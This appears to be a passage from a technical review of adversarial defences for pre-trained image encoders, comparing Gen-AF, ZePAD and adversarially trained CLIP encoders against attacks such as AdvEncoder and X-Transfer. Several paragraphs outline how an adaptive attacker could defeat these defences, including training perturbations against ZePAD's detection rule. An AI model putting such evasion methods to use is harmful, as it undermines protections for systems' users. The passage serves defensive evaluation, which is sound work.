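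The attackers in Gen-AF's main tests knew the original public encoder but not the retrained one. Some tests used perturbations made on other encoders, which is even harder for the attacker. A stronger test would recalculate the perturbation on the finished Gen-AF model. An attacker without access to that model could run Gen-AF on the public encoder with surrogate data and train a generator against the result. These stronger attacks matter particularly because a model that resists a fixed set of attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones. Gen-AF's published procedure creates its training attacks only once, whereas adversarial training usually creates new ones as the model changes.

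### ZePAD and its three encoders

ZePAD, introduced in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, aims to preserve clean accuracy and to need only one round of adversarial training for many tasks. It uses three encoders. Two are public and were trained by different methods, and the defender retrains them on altered images with a loss much like Gen-AF's. The defender trains the third only on local, clean data.

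Each encoder has its own classification head. ZePAD combines their answers and gives more weight to the more confident ones. If $m_i$ is the highest class probability from encoder $i$, the weight $W_i$ is

$$c_i=m_i\,e^{3(m_i-0.5)},\qquad W_i=\frac{c_i}{c_1+c_2+c_3}$$

If the two retrained encoders have top probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 for an altered image and the clean encoder has 0.4, their weights are 0.57, 0.37 and 0.06 respectively, so the clean encoder hardly affects the answer. On an unaltered image, the clean encoder is usually the most confident and has the most influence.

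This depends on the clean encoder being unsure about altered images. If an attack made the clean encoder assign a probability of 0.99 to a wrong class while the other two reached only 0.6, the clean encoder would receive 73% of the weight. That would be difficult without access to the defender's local encoder, but a perturbation that transfers well might do it.

ZePAD's tests, like Gen-AF's, use image-only ResNet18 encoders. The table compares the defences on STL10, a ten-class dataset, using a SimCLR encoder pre-trained on ImageNet. PGD-AT and MART are other forms of adversarial training.

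| Defence | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under AdvEncoder |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 22.19% | 19.04% |
| MART | 42.79% | 42.36% |
| TRADES | 50.79% | 50.66% |
| Gen-AF | 68.69% | 62.28% |
| ZePAD | 82.07% | 73.26% |

The older methods do so badly on clean images that they may have been run with unsuitable settings. Zhou, Li and colleagues matched the perturbation budget and the number of training passes across methods, but they don't mention giving the older methods Gen-AF's separate learning rates, which made a large difference in the Gen-AF ablation.

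The ZePAD paper criticises Gen-AF for lowering clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69% while raising accuracy on altered images from 35.58% to 62.28%. The clean-accuracy comparison appears to mix two encoders. In the Gen-AF paper, 81.99% is the clean accuracy of an ordinary model whose SimCLR encoder was pre-trained on CIFAR-10. The corresponding figure for the ImageNet encoder is 62.81%, so Gen-AF raised clean accuracy by about six points with that encoder. The general criticism still has some basis, since Gen-AF did lower clean accuracy in other settings.

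ZePAD's claim of "zero sacrifice" in clean accuracy is nearly true on average. With encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10, average clean accuracy fell by 0.12 points on STL10 and rose on the other five datasets. Some individual encoders lost more, up to 3.83 points. Much of the improvement comes from the local encoder. In an ablation on animal photographs, removing it lowered clean accuracy from 91.66% to 84.51%, slightly below the undefended model's 85.01%.

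In the ablation, combining the three encoders without adversarial training raised accuracy on altered images from 35.46% to 59.40%. Adversarial training raised it further, to 74.71%. AdvEncoder made its perturbation for only one of them, so the other two encoders faced an attack designed for a different network. An adaptive attacker could train a perturbation against the two public encoders and a local substitute for the third.

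Retraining once for many tasks is convenient but provides less protection than retraining for each task. For encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10, these are the average accuracies under AdvEncoder:

| Downstream dataset | No defence | Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training on the downstream dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 52.0% | 73.2% | 73.1% |
| ANIMALS10 | 54.2% | 73.9% | 88.5% |
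| GTSRB | 17.2% | 55.0% | 74.9% |
| ImageNet20 | 33.2% | 51.3% | 62.5% |
| SVHN | 13.1% | 59.5% | 87.0% |

These results come from what the ZePAD paper calls a semi-black-box setting, in which the attacker knows how the victim's public encoder was trained and on what data. The paper also includes white-box experiments, but the figures above don't measure resistance to an attacker who trains against the complete defence.

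### CLIP encoders with adversarial training

Adversarial training can also change CLIP's own image encoder. Huang and colleagues tested X-Transfer on two such encoders, TeCoA and FARE. TeCoA trains on labelled ImageNet pictures, while FARE uses no labels. Both learned to resist changes of up to 2/255 per pixel.

The table gives the share of the clean zero-shot classification score that X-Transfer removes, averaged over eight datasets. The faint pattern changes each pixel by at most 12/255. The second type has a penalty on its total Euclidean length instead of a limit per pixel.

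| X-Transfer perturbation | FARE | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern | 13.4% | 6.6% |
| Perturbation with a length penalty | 58.3% | 27.0% |
| Patch | 96.2% | 95.8% |

Adversarial training helps considerably against the faint pattern, which removed 69% to 76% of the score on ordinary CLIP encoders, depending on the surrogate pool. The protection varies by task. On traffic signs, the pattern still removed 33.0% of the score for the adversarially trained encoder FARE and 17.9% for TeCoA, another such encoder.

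The patch works about as well on these two encoders as on ordinary ones, where X-Transfer's strongest version removed 96.0%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the two encoders fail because their training covered only small changes to each pixel. That explanation is hard to judge because the size of X-Transfer's patch isn't fixed and they don't report how much of the image it covers. A patch that hides most of the picture would defeat any classifier, so these figures can't be applied to AdvCLIP's patch, which covers 3%. Testing a plain grey patch of the same size as X-Transfer's would show how much of the damage comes from covering the image.

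The results for the faint pattern don't show that FARE and TeCoA encoders would resist an attacker who expected them, because X-Transfer's surrogate pools contain no adversarially trained encoders. An attacker could add FARE and TeCoA to the pool. X-Transfer's selection rule would then pick them often, because it favours encoders that the current perturbation fails to fool.

Huang and colleagues note that adversarial training often lowers accuracy on clean images and requires a lot of computation. They measure attack success relative to each encoder's own clean score, so their success rates don't show this drop in accuracy.

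### Detecting altered images

A detector only has to flag that an image may have been altered, not recover the correct answer. The system can then reject the image or ask a person to check it.

ZePAD can act as a detector without further training. It flags an image if the retrained encoders' confidence exceeds the clean encoder's by more than 0.1. Averaged over eleven encoders, this rule correctly identified 82.5% of images as clean or altered on CIFAR-10, 79.0% on ANIMALS10, 72.1% on GTSRB and 63.9% on SVHN. The altered images came from AdvEncoder, which was not designed to evade the rule.

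Even a detector with the best of these accuracies would raise many false alarms in practice. Suppose one image in a thousand is altered and the detector correctly classifies 82.5% of both clean and altered images. Among 1,000 images, it would flag about 175 clean ones and usually the altered one, so about one warning in 200 would be correct. The ZePAD paper gives overall accuracy without separating false alarms from missed attacks. A defender would need both error rates before choosing a threshold.

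An adaptive attacker could also add the detector's rule to the training loss, with a penalty whenever the retrained encoders become more confident than the clean one. The perturbation would then have to cause an error while keeping the confidence scores close together. The attacker would need a good substitute for the local encoder, so keeping it and its training data private would make the attack harder.
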